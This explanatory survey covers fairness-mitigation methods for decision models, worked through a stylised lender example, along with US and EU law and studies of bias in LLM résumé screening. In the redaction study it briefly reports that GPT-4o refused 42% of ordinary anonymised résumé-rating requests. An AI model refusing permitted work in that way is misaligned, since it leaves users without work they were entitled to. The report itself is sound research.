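The game stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by changing strategy. The result is a mixture of all the classifiers trained along the way, and the system picks one at random for each new applicant.

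For demographic parity between two groups of equal size, the prices reduce to a single number δ, which the method adds to the cost of a yes in one group and subtracts in the other. A wrong decision costs 1 and a right one 0 before this adjustment. The weight of a case is the difference between its two costs, and its label is the cheaper decision. With δ at 0.4, the lender's training cases look like this:

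| Applicant | Cost of a no | Cost of a yes | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, would repay | 1 | 0.4 | yes | 0.6 |
| A, would default | 0 | 1.4 | no | 1.4 |
| B, would repay | 1 | −0.4 | yes | 1.4 |
| B, would default | 0 | 0.6 | no | 0.6 |

Kamiran and Calders' reweighing produced a similar pattern of weights (0.75, 1.375, 1.5 and 0.79), but it computes them once from the data, whereas the auditor keeps changing them in response to the trained classifiers' decisions. If δ rises above 1, rejection carries a smaller penalty than approval even for A's repayers, and the method relabels cases as well as reweighting them.

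The lender's game starts with δ at zero and a gap of 45 points, so the auditor raises δ. Above 0.2, the trainer's best classifier refuses A's middle band, which reduces the gap to 15 points. Above 0.4, it also accepts B's middle band, and the gap becomes 15 points in B's favour, so the auditor lowers δ. δ then stays near 0.4 while the trainer alternates between the last two classifiers. A mixture that uses each half the time accepts 40% of both groups.

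No single classifier in this example achieves parity, because the lender cannot tell the 300 people in B's middle band apart. The mixture gives each of them a 50% chance of a loan. A bank might struggle to justify this lottery to a refused applicant. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version, grid search, which tries a range of fixed penalties on disparity and keeps the single classifier with the best trade-off. The lender's classifier would still leave a gap of 15 points in favor of one group or the other. Grid search also becomes impractical with more groups, since four groups require a search in three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

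The limit the developer sets can also be misleading. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standardised descriptions of mitigation methods, notes that with grid search the gap between two groups can be twice the chosen limit. The constraint compares each group with the whole population, so one group can be above the average by the full limit while the other is below it by the same amount.

The finished classifiers need features that reveal a person's group, even though they do not need the group itself. If the lender removed the postcode and kept only the credit band, acceptance rates would be equal only if the model accepted the high and low bands equally often. The most accurate rule of this kind refuses everybody and is right 55% of the time. With the postcode, the same constraint lowers accuracy by only 6 points, because the model can use the postcode as a proxy for group and treat the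 same band differently in different neighbourhoods.

The method can handle demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and several other measures. It cannot handle calibration or predictive parity because both are rates among the people who receive a particular score or decision, and changing the classifier changes who those people are. Agarwal and colleagues designed the method for yes-or-no outcomes, and *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends it to outcomes with more than two values.

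Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on predicting income, reoffending, bar exam results and whether someone has a prestigious occupation. On held-out cases, it matched or beat the alternatives within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity, while threshold adjustment removed it but sometimes increased errors. Most methods lost little accuracy, except on the occupation data, which came from the Dutch census.

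### Adversarial debiasing

Madras and colleagues used an adversary to remove information about the group from a description of each person. Adversarial debiasing applies the idea to the decision model's output. In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018) train a predictor to estimate the outcome and an adversary to guess the person's group from that estimate. If L_P is the predictor's loss and L_A the adversary's, the adversary minimises L_A while the predictor in effect minimises

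$$L_P - \alpha L_A$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The adversary's inputs determine which measure the method enforces. For demographic parity, it sees only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also sees the true outcome, so it gains only from information about the group that the outcome does not already contain. For equal opportunity, it trains only on real positives.

Subtracting the adversary's loss is not quite enough, because a step that improves the prediction may also help the adversary. Zhang and colleagues remove the part of the step that lies along the adversary's gradient. With W for the predictor's parameters, the predictor moves against the direction

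$$\nabla_W L_P - \mathrm{proj}_{\nabla_W L_A} \nabla_W L_P - \alpha \nabla_W L_A$$

On the Adult data, with equalized odds as the goal, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences between men and women were small enough to be due to chance.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
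| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap in true positive rates narrowed almost entirely because the debiased model correctly identified fewer high-earning men. It identified 2 more of the 590 high-earning women in the test data and 222 fewer of the 3,256 high-earning men. If a positive prediction meant a loan, training for equal opportunity would have barely helped the women it was meant to benefit.

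Training two networks against each other is also unstable. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "hard to get right" and report that poor settings quickly make it diverge. Their first attempts on the Adult data often ended closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They fixed this by increasing α and shrinking the predictor's steps as training went on. They prove that a predictor that converges will satisfy the chosen measure, but the proof assumes that the adversary is strong enough and that the loss meets conditions neural networks generally violate. The method remains popular, and researchers have since tried it on hospital data from the UK and Vietnam.

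### Constrained gradient boosting

Banks and insurers often use gradient boosting, which builds a model out of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. Adversarial debiasing in the form above doesn't work with these trees, because it requires a predictor that trains by adjusting its parameters along a gradient. The reductions method works with boosting, but it must build a complete new model in each of its own rounds. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) instead puts the constraint inside the boosting process.

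FairGBM alternates between two updates as it adds trees. It fits the next tree to the gradient of the ordinary loss plus λ times a smooth substitute for the disparity. It then adjusts λ according to the real disparity:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta \times \text{real violation}\big)$$

where η is a step size. The trees need a smooth function, but λ does not. If the substitute understates the real gap, λ keeps rising, which puts more pressure on the next trees. The theory again calls for a random mixture, this time of the model's successive stages. In practice, Cruz and colleagues note, the final stage alone often performs about as well.

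They compared the methods on 1.6 million census records. The task was to predict income, and the goal was equal false negative rates for men and women. Each method was limited to 100 models.

| Method | Accuracy | Fairness score (100% = equal rates) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, unconstrained | 81.1% | 74.6% | 4.6 hours |
| Reductions method | 81.6% | 93.8% | 99.4 hours |
| FairGBM | 81.7% | 99.3% | 9.9 hours |

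The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance. FairGBM took about twice as long as plain LightGBM, the boosting software both methods build on, and the reductions method took nearly 22 times as long.

The second test used half a million online applications for bank accounts, of which about 1% were fraudulent. The bank allowed its model to block at most 5% of honest customers, and Cruz and colleagues wanted that share to be equal across age groups. They left out the reductions method because its mixture gives only a yes or a no, so they could not adjust a score threshold to meet the 5% limit. FairGBM caught 66% of the fraud and had a fairness score of 88%, while the unconstrained model caught 61% and had a fairness score of 67%. Grid search reached a fairness score of 98% but caught only 24% of the fraud. All the FairGBM researchers were affiliated with Feedzai, a company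 that sells fraud detection.

### Fairness in pretrained models for tables

All the methods so far train a new model for each task. Tabular foundation models, which are neural networks already trained on a huge number of tables, don't need this step. A bank can give such a network several thousand past cases with known outcomes, and the network predicts new cases without any change to its parameters, so there is no task-specific training to constrain.

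In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) build group fairness into pretraining. They generate 300,000 artificial tables and treat a random column in each as the protected attribute. Their network, FairTFM, has one output that predicts the outcome and another that predicts the group. Both outputs are trained to be accurate, but the gradient from the group output changes sign before it reaches the rest of the network. The shared part therefore learns to remove information about the group, much as the predictor does in adversarial debiasing. A user marks the protected attribute in the past cases, and the network then predicts outcomes for new people without seeing their group.

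Kenfack and colleagues tested FairTFM on 120 tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey. Each task combines one of five outcomes, such as income or employment, with one of three protected attributes (sex, age or race) and one of eight states. The figures below are averages over all the tasks, and gaps are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap in acceptance rates | Gap in true positive rates |
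|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model) | 77.0% | 12.1 | 9.8 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 74.4% | 11.6 | 9.7 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 | 2.5 |

At the weaker setting, FairTFM is about 4 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5 and removes about a third of each gap. Much of that accuracy loss may come from the network itself, which Kenfack and colleagues deliberately kept small. On ten of the tasks, they compared FairTFM with the same network without the fairness components, and the two had similar accuracy. The stronger setting clearly reduces accuracy more.

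FairTFM does not replace methods that train for a particular task. On income data from Alabama, with age as the protected attribute, boosted trees and other standard models trained with the reductions method achieved better trade-offs between accuracy and equalized odds than FairTFM did. With sex as the protected attribute, FairTFM was at least as good. The artificial protected attributes are random columns, which may not relate to the rest of the data as race or sex does in a real dataset.

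### When the constraint does not hold on new data

A constraint applies to the training data, so a model can satisfy it there and still violate it on new data. In the extreme case, a model flexible enough to memorise its training labels has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% on those data in every group. It already meets equalized odds perfectly, so the constraint changes nothing, and the disparity appears only when the model is used on new applicants.

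Sampling error causes a milder version of the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for most types of model, the possible excess over the limit shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so halving the excess takes four times as many cases. Equalized odds leaves fewer cases for each estimate, because the method must estimate rates separately for repayers and defaulters. *FIFA* (2022) modifies the training loss to make fairness carry over better to new data, and reports improvements when this change is combined with the reductions method.

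Kenfack and colleagues trained XGBoost with the reductions method on 12 tasks from six other datasets. They set a tolerance of 0.01, which should keep the gap in acceptance rates to around 2 points in training. On test data the gap averaged 6.8 points, compared with 10.0 points for ordinary XGBoost. Some of the test gap is noise, because some of the test sets are small. The German credit data leave only 200 people for testing. If those people divide into groups of 140 and 60 with the same true approval rate of 70%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 7 points.

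The tolerance also seems to have had little effect in this experiment. At 0.90, which should practically switch the constraint off, the average gap was 6.6 points. The results are therefore weak evidence about how closely the method can hold a limit, but they show that the tolerance a developer sets may be a poor guide to the disparity applicants experience. It is safer to measure the gap on held-out data and tighten the limit if necessary, which requires enough people from every group in that data.

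## Adjusting scores and thresholds after training

Post-processing adjusts only a finished model's outputs. It usually takes the least effort of any approach, and it is often the only option for a bank that bought its model from a vendor and cannot retrain it. Hardt and colleagues published the best-known method together with their definitions of equalized odds and equal opportunity.

### One threshold per group

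The method keeps the score and chooses a separate threshold for each group. To find the thresholds, the developer plots each group's true positive rate against its false positive rate while the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. The result is the group's ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic"). The invented lender's score has only three bands, so its curve has two points between the ends:

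| Bands accepted | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| High | 10% | 60% |
| High and middle | 40% | 90% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Both groups have the same curve because the bands work equally well in both. The lender can also use a lottery to reach any point on a straight line between two rows. For example, accepting the high band and a random half of the middle band gives a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 75%.

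The unconstrained model puts group A in the third row and group B in the second. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. The lender has 900 repayers and 1,100 defaulters in total, so a common point produces this many wrong decisions:

$$900\,(1 - TPR) + 1{,}100 \times FPR$$

The lender makes 470 wrong decisions if it accepts only the high band, 530 if it accepts the high and middle bands, and 900 if it refuses everybody. The best rule accepts only the high band in both groups and is right 76.5% of the time, the same result as reweighing. The threshold on repayment probability can be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.90 in A and between 0.30 and 0.72 in B. These ranges overlap, so a single threshold of 0.65 would work for both groups, but most real scores need a different threshold for each group.

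For demographic parity, the developer compares acceptance rates instead. The lender's best rule is the one the reductions method reached, which accepts the high band in both groups and a random half of B's middle band. It accepts 40% of each group and has an accuracy of 73.5%. Below 40%, each extra acceptance in A comes from the high band and adds 0.8 correct decisions on average, which outweighs the 0.4 lost by accepting someone from B's middle band. Above 40%, each extra acceptance in A comes from the middle band and adds only 0.2, too little to offset the loss in B.

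### Correcting yes-or-no decisions

Sometimes the developer has only the model's decisions and not its scores. Hardt and colleagues then choose two probabilities for each group g: the chance p₁ that a yes stays a yes, and the chance p₀ that a no becomes a yes. The new true positive rate is

$$TPR'_g = p_{1g}\,TPR_g + p_{0g}\,(1 - TPR_g)$$

and the new false positive rate follows the same pattern. The best choice solves

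$$\min_{p}\ \sum_g \big[n^+_g (1 - TPR'_g) + n^-_g\, FPR'_g\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad TPR'_A = TPR'_B,\ \ FPR'_A = FPR'_B$$

where n⁺ and n⁻ are a group's numbers of real positives and real negatives, and every probability is between 0 and 1. All the terms are linear in the four probabilities, so this is a small linear programme that standard software solves at once. It needs no individual records, only each group's size, base rate and two error rates.

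For the lender, the solution is to cancel 3 in 13 of A's approvals and approve 3 in 13 of B's refusals, both at random. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 69% and a false positive rate of 31%. Accuracy is 69.2%, about 7 percentage points lower than with the score, because random cancellation affects approvals in the high band as often as in the middle band.

### When the score works less well for one group

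Suppose the bands separated B's applicants less well, so that 50% of its repayers were in the high band, 30% in the middle and 20% in the low, with the reverse for defaulters. B's curve would then run below A's everywhere except at the two ends. Fixed thresholds would give equalized odds only if they accepted everybody or nobody.

Hardt and colleagues solve this by randomising between two thresholds. The lender approves applicants above both, rejects those below both, and decides at random for those in between. In this version of the example, the best common point is B's current one, with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 20%. The lender has to bring A down to that point. It could place A's upper threshold above the whole scale and the lower one inside the middle band, so that 60% of A's high band and 47% of its middle band get loans. Accuracy drops from 74.5% to 66.5%,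 and decisions in B stay the same.

Equal opportunity reduces accuracy less because it does not constrain false positive rates. The lender would accept everyone in A's high band, everyone in B's high band and a third of B's middle band, with an accuracy of 69.5%. If scores are continuous, the developer never needs to randomize decisions to achieve equal opportunity, because one threshold per group can always give the desired true positive rate.

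Hardt and colleagues found the same ordering in 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which they grouped by whether the borrower was Asian, white, Hispanic or black. They imagined a lender that makes money on people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account, and calculated its profit under five rules.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
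| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The score predicted default best for white borrowers. Equalized odds prevents the lender from benefiting from this, because it must classify everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to predict. As a result, borrowers of every race who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan. The exact percentages depend on the 82% break-even point, and default on any account is far more common than default on a new loan.

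Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the score is the best possible estimate from the features and the group, no retrained model can satisfy equalized odds with a smaller loss than the corrected model. If the score is close to the best, the corrected model is too. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, cite later work that found conditions under which post-processing is not optimal, and researchers have since tested the question on a large scale. Because even the best correction of a poor score may be a poor model, Hardt and colleagues recommend looking for better features and more data first.

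### Looser limits and reject-option classification

A developer can also allow a gap of a chosen size instead of requiring equality. If the lender tolerates a difference of 10 percentage points in each error rate, it can accept a third of A's middle band, and accuracy rises from 76.5% to 77.5%. If it only wants to satisfy the four-fifths rule, it can accept 40% of A and 32% of B, which gives an accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 73.5% under full demographic parity.

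Reject-option classification is a simpler way to adjust borderline decisions. As *BiMi Sheets* describes it, the developer sets a range of uncertain scores around the threshold, then accepts everyone in that range from the disadvantaged group and rejects everyone in it from the advantaged group. Waller and colleagues give the example of a model that rejects a woman with a confidence of only 0.55, a decision the method changes to an acceptance. The rationale is that prejudice is most likely to have affected close decisions.

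For the lender, a zone from 0.35 to 0.65 contains only A's middle band. Refusing applicants in this band produces the same rule as equalized odds. A zone from 0.25 to 0.75 also contains B's middle band and reproduces the result of relabelling, with a gap in B's favour and an accuracy of 70.5%. No zone gives the lender equal acceptance rates. The method is equivalent to setting two group thresholds at equal distances from 0.5. It is easy to tune because there is only one number to set, but it can miss better combinations of thresholds.

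Waller and colleagues warn that post-processing makes it easy to manipulate a fairness measure, for instance by approving randomly chosen people until the groups' acceptance rates match. Developers should therefore report each group's error rates along with the measure the method targets.

### Keeping the scores calibrated

Group thresholds are enough when the institution uses only the decision. Judges and other officials who read the score also need it to be calibrated. Pleiss and colleagues asked how much of equalized odds a developer can keep if the scores must stay calibrated in each group.

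They measure errors directly from the scores, using the averages in Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions. The generalised false positive rate is the average score of real negatives (0.39 in A and 0.20 in B). The generalised false negative rate is the average amount by which the scores of real positives fall short of 1 (0.26 in A and 0.47 in B). Calibration fixes the ratio of the first rate to the second at p/(1 − p), where p is the group's base rate.

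On a graph of one error rate against the other, each base rate has its own line, and the lines meet only where both error rates are zero. Unless prediction is perfect, a developer can therefore equalise only one of the error rates, or one weighted sum of them.

To do this, Pleiss and colleagues make the scores worse for the group with the lower error. They pick a random share α of that group and replace each person's score with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, because a random sample of A's applicants does repay 60% of the time. The share is

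$$\alpha = \frac{g_{high} - g_{low}}{g_{base} - g_{low}}$$

where g is the chosen error measure, "high" and "low" stand for the two groups' current errors, and "base" is the error of the better-served group if everyone in it received the base rate.

To equalise the sum of the two error rates, the lender sets α to 1/15 and replaces the scores of about 67 applicants from A with 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, all 67 then get a loan, including about 20 from the low band, so the gap in acceptance rates grows from 45 to 47 points. The lender cannot equalise the false negative rate alone, because even if everyone in A received 0.60, A's rate would rise only to 0.40, still below B's 0.47.

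Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem in the COMPAS data, where no calibrated score could equalise the false positive rates of black and white defendants. On the Adult data, they could equalise men's and women's false negative rates, but the gap in false positive rates grew. The method added little error only on a dataset of 906 heart patients, where the weighted sum of false positive and false negative rates was already similar for the two age groups.

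They acknowledge that the method helps nobody in the worse-served group and that it discards information about randomly chosen people, which most practitioners would reject in medicine or criminal justice. They also prove that no other method can satisfy the same two conditions with fewer errors. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates and, where possible, improving the predictions for the worse-served group.

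### Tuning on validation data

Developers can work around overfitting, where a model memorises its training data, by choosing thresholds on validation data that the model has never seen. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) built the open-source toolkit *OxonFair* on this principle. They compared it with the reductions method in the Fairlearn toolkit, using standard models with default settings and equal opportunity as the goal.

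| Model and data | Accuracy on test data, reductions / OxonFair | Gap in true positive rates on test data, reductions / OxonFair |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Adult | 81% / 81% | 8.8 / 1.1 points |
| Random forest, Adult | 86% / 86% | 7.5 / 3.3 points |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 89% / 87% | 11.8 / 2.9 points |

All three models made no errors on their training data, so the reductions method had no gap to remove. The comparison shows the danger of overfitting more than a general advantage of adjusting thresholds. Delaney and colleagues note that careful tuning can prevent this overfitting on tabular data, and that the two toolkits then perform about equally well. They also altered the heart attack data to create a disparity.

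OxonFair tries a grid of threshold combinations and keeps the best-performing one that meets the constraint. It sorts each group by score once and keeps running totals of positives and negatives, so it can look up the error counts for any threshold without rereading the data. The number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of groups. On the Adult data, the search took 0.04 seconds for two groups and 43 seconds for five.

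Because the toolkit only counts outcomes, it can enforce almost any target based on right and wrong decisions, such as a minimum true positive rate for every group. If the lender requires at least 75%, it keeps all its loans in A and adds a random half of B's middle band. Accuracy is 76.5%, the same as under the best equalized-odds rule. That rule takes loans away from people in A. With the minimum rate, the lender instead gives loans to 150 more people in B, but the groups' true positive rates still differ by 15 points.

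OxonFair normally uses one fixed threshold per group, which Delaney and colleagues acknowledge is not optimal for equalized odds. But thresholds are easy to change, so an institution can retune them for a new population if it has outcome and group data for that population.

### Objections to lotteries and separate cut-offs

Under demographic parity, the lender refuses everyone in A's middle band, where 60% would repay, and accepts a random half of B's middle band, where 30% would. Applicants refused in A's middle band could fairly complain that people half as likely to repay got loans, and those refused in B's could complain that identical applicants got loans by chance.

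The complaint about the lottery is easier to answer. The people in B's middle band look identical to the lender, which could otherwise only accept or refuse them all. A lottery is also compatible with Dwork and colleagues' principle, which Hardt and colleagues summarise as giving similar people a similar distribution over outcomes. With a finer score, demographic parity and equal opportunity would hardly need a lottery. Equalized odds is harder to defend when the curves differ, because the lender then randomises among people it can tell apart and refuses some of its safest applicants.

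Hardt and colleagues defend separate cut-offs because they shift the burden of a model's uncertainty from borrowers to the lender. If a lender only maximises profit, a small group that the model predicts badly gets few loans, and the lender has little reason to improve its predictions. Under equal opportunity, the lender must accept more people from that group until enough of those who would repay get loans. The extra defaults cost the lender money, so it has a reason to collect better data. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because defaults can also harm borrowers. As Waller and colleagues point out, a borrower who defaults may end up with a damaged credit score and struggle to get another loan.

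Whether a separate cut-off corrects an injustice or creates one can also depend on facts that are not in the data. Hardt and colleagues describe two situations:

- The most accurate score uses a feature such as the language an applicant speaks at home, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the group. Equalized odds removes this profiling.
- Repayment depends only on wealth, the groups differ in wealth, and the most accurate score is wealth itself. Equalized odds then shifts people's scores according to their group.

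The two constructed cases have exactly the same statistics for groups, scores and outcomes, so a developer cannot determine which one applies by testing a model's results. The developer needs to know how the features come to predict the outcome.

### Who needs to know the group, and when

Every method described so far requires data on group membership, if only to measure the disparity. Some also require it for each new applicant, which limits where an institution can use them.

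| Method | Group records for development | Group of each new applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing, relabelling, synthetic cases | Yes | No |
| Feature repair, optimized pre-processing | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation tuning | Yes | Yes |
| Covariance limits, reductions method, adversarial debiasing, FairGBM | Yes | No |
| Group thresholds, reject option, calibrated equalized odds | Yes | Yes |
| Thresholds for inferred groups | Yes | No, but a guess |

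When new applicants' groups are unknown, Delaney and colleagues train a second model to predict them and set a threshold for each predicted group. They choose thresholds that keep the disparity between the true groups small, so they still need a validation sample that records each person's true group.

Suppose the lender has no postcodes and guesses each person's group from their surname. The guesses are right 80% of the time in each group, and the errors are unrelated to repayment. If the lender treated the guesses as facts, it would accept the high band and half of the middle band among people it guessed to be in B. The true acceptance rates would then be 43% in A and 37% in B. To reach parity, it has to accept 83% of the middle band among people it guessed to be in B. Both true groups then have an acceptance rate of 45%, and accuracy is 73.0%, only half a point lower than with perfect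 knowledge of group membership.

Real guesses about group membership may be less accurate, and their errors may be related to the outcome. Delaney and colleagues tested inferred groups on hate speech and toxic comments, where short texts reveal little about a writer's sex or religion. Using the recorded groups instead brought no reliable improvement, and they concluded that the shortage of positive examples was the bigger problem. The recorded groups can also be wrong, because outsiders assigned many of them and the people concerned might describe themselves differently.

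For neural networks, Delaney and colleagues can merge the decision model and the model that guesses group membership into a single network. The merged network has no group input and no visible group thresholds, yet it makes the same adjustments. They call what their toolkit does a form of positive discrimination and warn that it may be inappropriate for legal or ethical reasons in many settings.

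### What American law allows

American civil rights law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating people differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without adequate justification. Setting a separate threshold for each race can remove a disparate impact, but it may count as disparate treatment. Since 1991, the Civil Rights Act has explicitly prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores on employment tests according to race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

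Methods that need group records only during development carry less of this risk and are the natural way to look for a less discriminatory alternative. An institution can usually defend a rule that has a disparate impact by showing that it serves a legitimate need, but the defence can fail if another rule would serve that need with less harm. A careful lender therefore trains many models, compares their accuracy and disparity, and records why it chose one. The doctrine does not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up for a given reduction in disparity. For instance, if the lender could narrow the gap by refusing A's middle band, a court would have to decide whether a rule that is 3 points less accurate met the lender's needs equally well.

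Since 2025 the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. In 2026 the Justice Department issued its opinion and the employment commission voted against the four-fifths rule.

In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a final rule, effective 21 July, deleting the "effects test" that had been in the credit regulations since 1977. The bureau said the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not authorize disparate-impact liability", according to HousingWire. The law firm Husch Blackwell reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it as proposed. Another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises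 ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, notes that the courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act.

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, took the opposite position in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability remains lawful and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. They also endorse data collection as a way for institutions to check their practices. The attorneys general create no new obligations in the guidance, but they tell lenders and employers in their states to expect enforcement.

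Federal agencies are less likely to pursue a nationwide lender for disparate impact, but states may do so, and disparate treatment is still banned everywhere. The lender therefore still has reason to measure disparities and look for better models, but group thresholds are the riskiest correction. With the reductions method, the lender's model can use postcodes to make the same decisions as group thresholds, without recording anyone's race. It is not obvious that this should be lawful if the thresholds are not.

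### What European law allows

Waller and colleagues point out that positive discrimination is illegal in the United Kingdom and that researchers rarely discuss whether their methods amount to it. They also describe the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) as a barrier because it restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health. A developer may therefore be unable to record the attribute whose effects it wants to correct.

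The EU's AI Act of 2024 made an exception for this purpose, but only for providers of high-risk systems, a category that includes many models used in employment, education and access to essential services. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which the Parliament and Council adopted on 8 July 2026, replaced that exception with a broader one, Article 4a. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. All of them may process sensitive data only where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and under these conditions:

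- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough;
- the organisation limits re-use of the data, protects them with measures such as pseudonyms, and controls and documents access;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them;
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first;
- its records explain why it needed the data.

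The European Commission had proposed the lower standard of necessity. The Parliament and the Council insisted on strict necessity, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Act's article permits but does not require bias correction for systems outside the high-risk category and for organisations that only use a high-risk system. The amended Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but it postpones this duty from August 2026 to December 2027 for most decision models, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

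Article 4a suits methods that use group records during development and then discard them. Group thresholds fit less easily, because the institution needs the sensitive attribute again for every new applicant. The article also covers only the use of data. Equality law governs whether an institution may apply a different cut-off to each ethnic group.

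## Reducing disparities when the decision model is a language model

An employer can give a résumé and a job description to a large language model (LLM), such as GPT or Claude, and ask whether to interview the applicant. The model was trained on a broad collection of text, not on the employer's past decisions, so the employer has no training cases to reweight and no training objective to constrain. Applications rarely state a person's race or sex, but names, pronouns and wording suggest both. Many employers also use the model through its developer's online service and control only the prompt, which is the text containing their instructions and the application.

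These employers can remove identifying details from the application or tell the model not to discriminate. An organisation that can change the model itself can also fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) or edit how it represents race and sex internally.

### Testing with paired applications

To measure whether a correction works, researchers give the model two copies of the same application that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. Economists developed this method by sending fictitious applications to real employers. Suppose that in b of n pairs the model accepts only the first version, and in c pairs it accepts only the second. The gap in acceptance rates is (b − c)/n, and McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce:

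$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants, using real American job postings. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, accepted only the applicant with a typically white name in 953 pairs and only the one with a typically black name in 443. This gap of 2.1 percentage points has a test value of 186, and any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The 13 later models showed either no significant gap or a preference for black names, of up to 3.0 points. Most of them also preferred women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap by race or sex.

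A model can pass a paired test and still accept groups at different rates. If the invented lender accepts only the high band, changing an applicant's postcode never changes the decision, but the lender still accepts 40% of group A and 25% of group B. The test doesn't require records of true outcomes, but without them it cannot show whether the model picks good candidates.

Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, so some pairs disagree by chance. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) therefore scores each unchanged CV several times and compares the effect of a group signal with the variation in those scores.

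### Removing identifying details

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested redaction on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, rated each résumé from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names raised the overall rating by 0.16 points on average. A filter that replaced the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of this difference. This was inevitable because the versions differed only in the name, so the redacted prompts were identical. Unexpectedly, GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the redacted requests.

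Résumés can signal gender through wording as well as names. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave 2,484 résumés male or female names and pronouns, and added wording stereotypically linked to men or women, such as "decisive" or "empathetic". Five mostly older models estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. On 300 of the résumés, the researchers then combined male names with female-coded wording and the reverse. Where names and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Redacting names would have left much of the gap in place. Some of the wording, such as "business leader", could be relevant to pay, so the part of the gap due to wording is not necessarily all unfair.

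Removing every signal of sex or ethnicity from a résumé is hard. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that sex remained strongly predictable from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that languages and hobbies still revealed ethnicity and sex in anonymised résumés in Singapore. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Removing such links would also hide where someone studied, which an employer may have good reasons to want to know.

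### Instructions not to discriminate

In 2023, instructing the model looked like a promising way to reduce disparities. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan or grant parole, and varied the person's age, race and sex. They measured discrimination as a difference in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a yes. A difference of 1 raises a 50% chance of a yes to 73%.

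Compared with a 60-year-old white man, Claude 2 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and it disfavoured people over 60. Some instructions, such as telling the model that discrimination was illegal or asking it to decide as if it had seen a redacted profile, cut the average difference to about 0.15 in log-odds, which turns a 50% chance into 54%. The new answers correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the instructions had not made the model treat every case alike.

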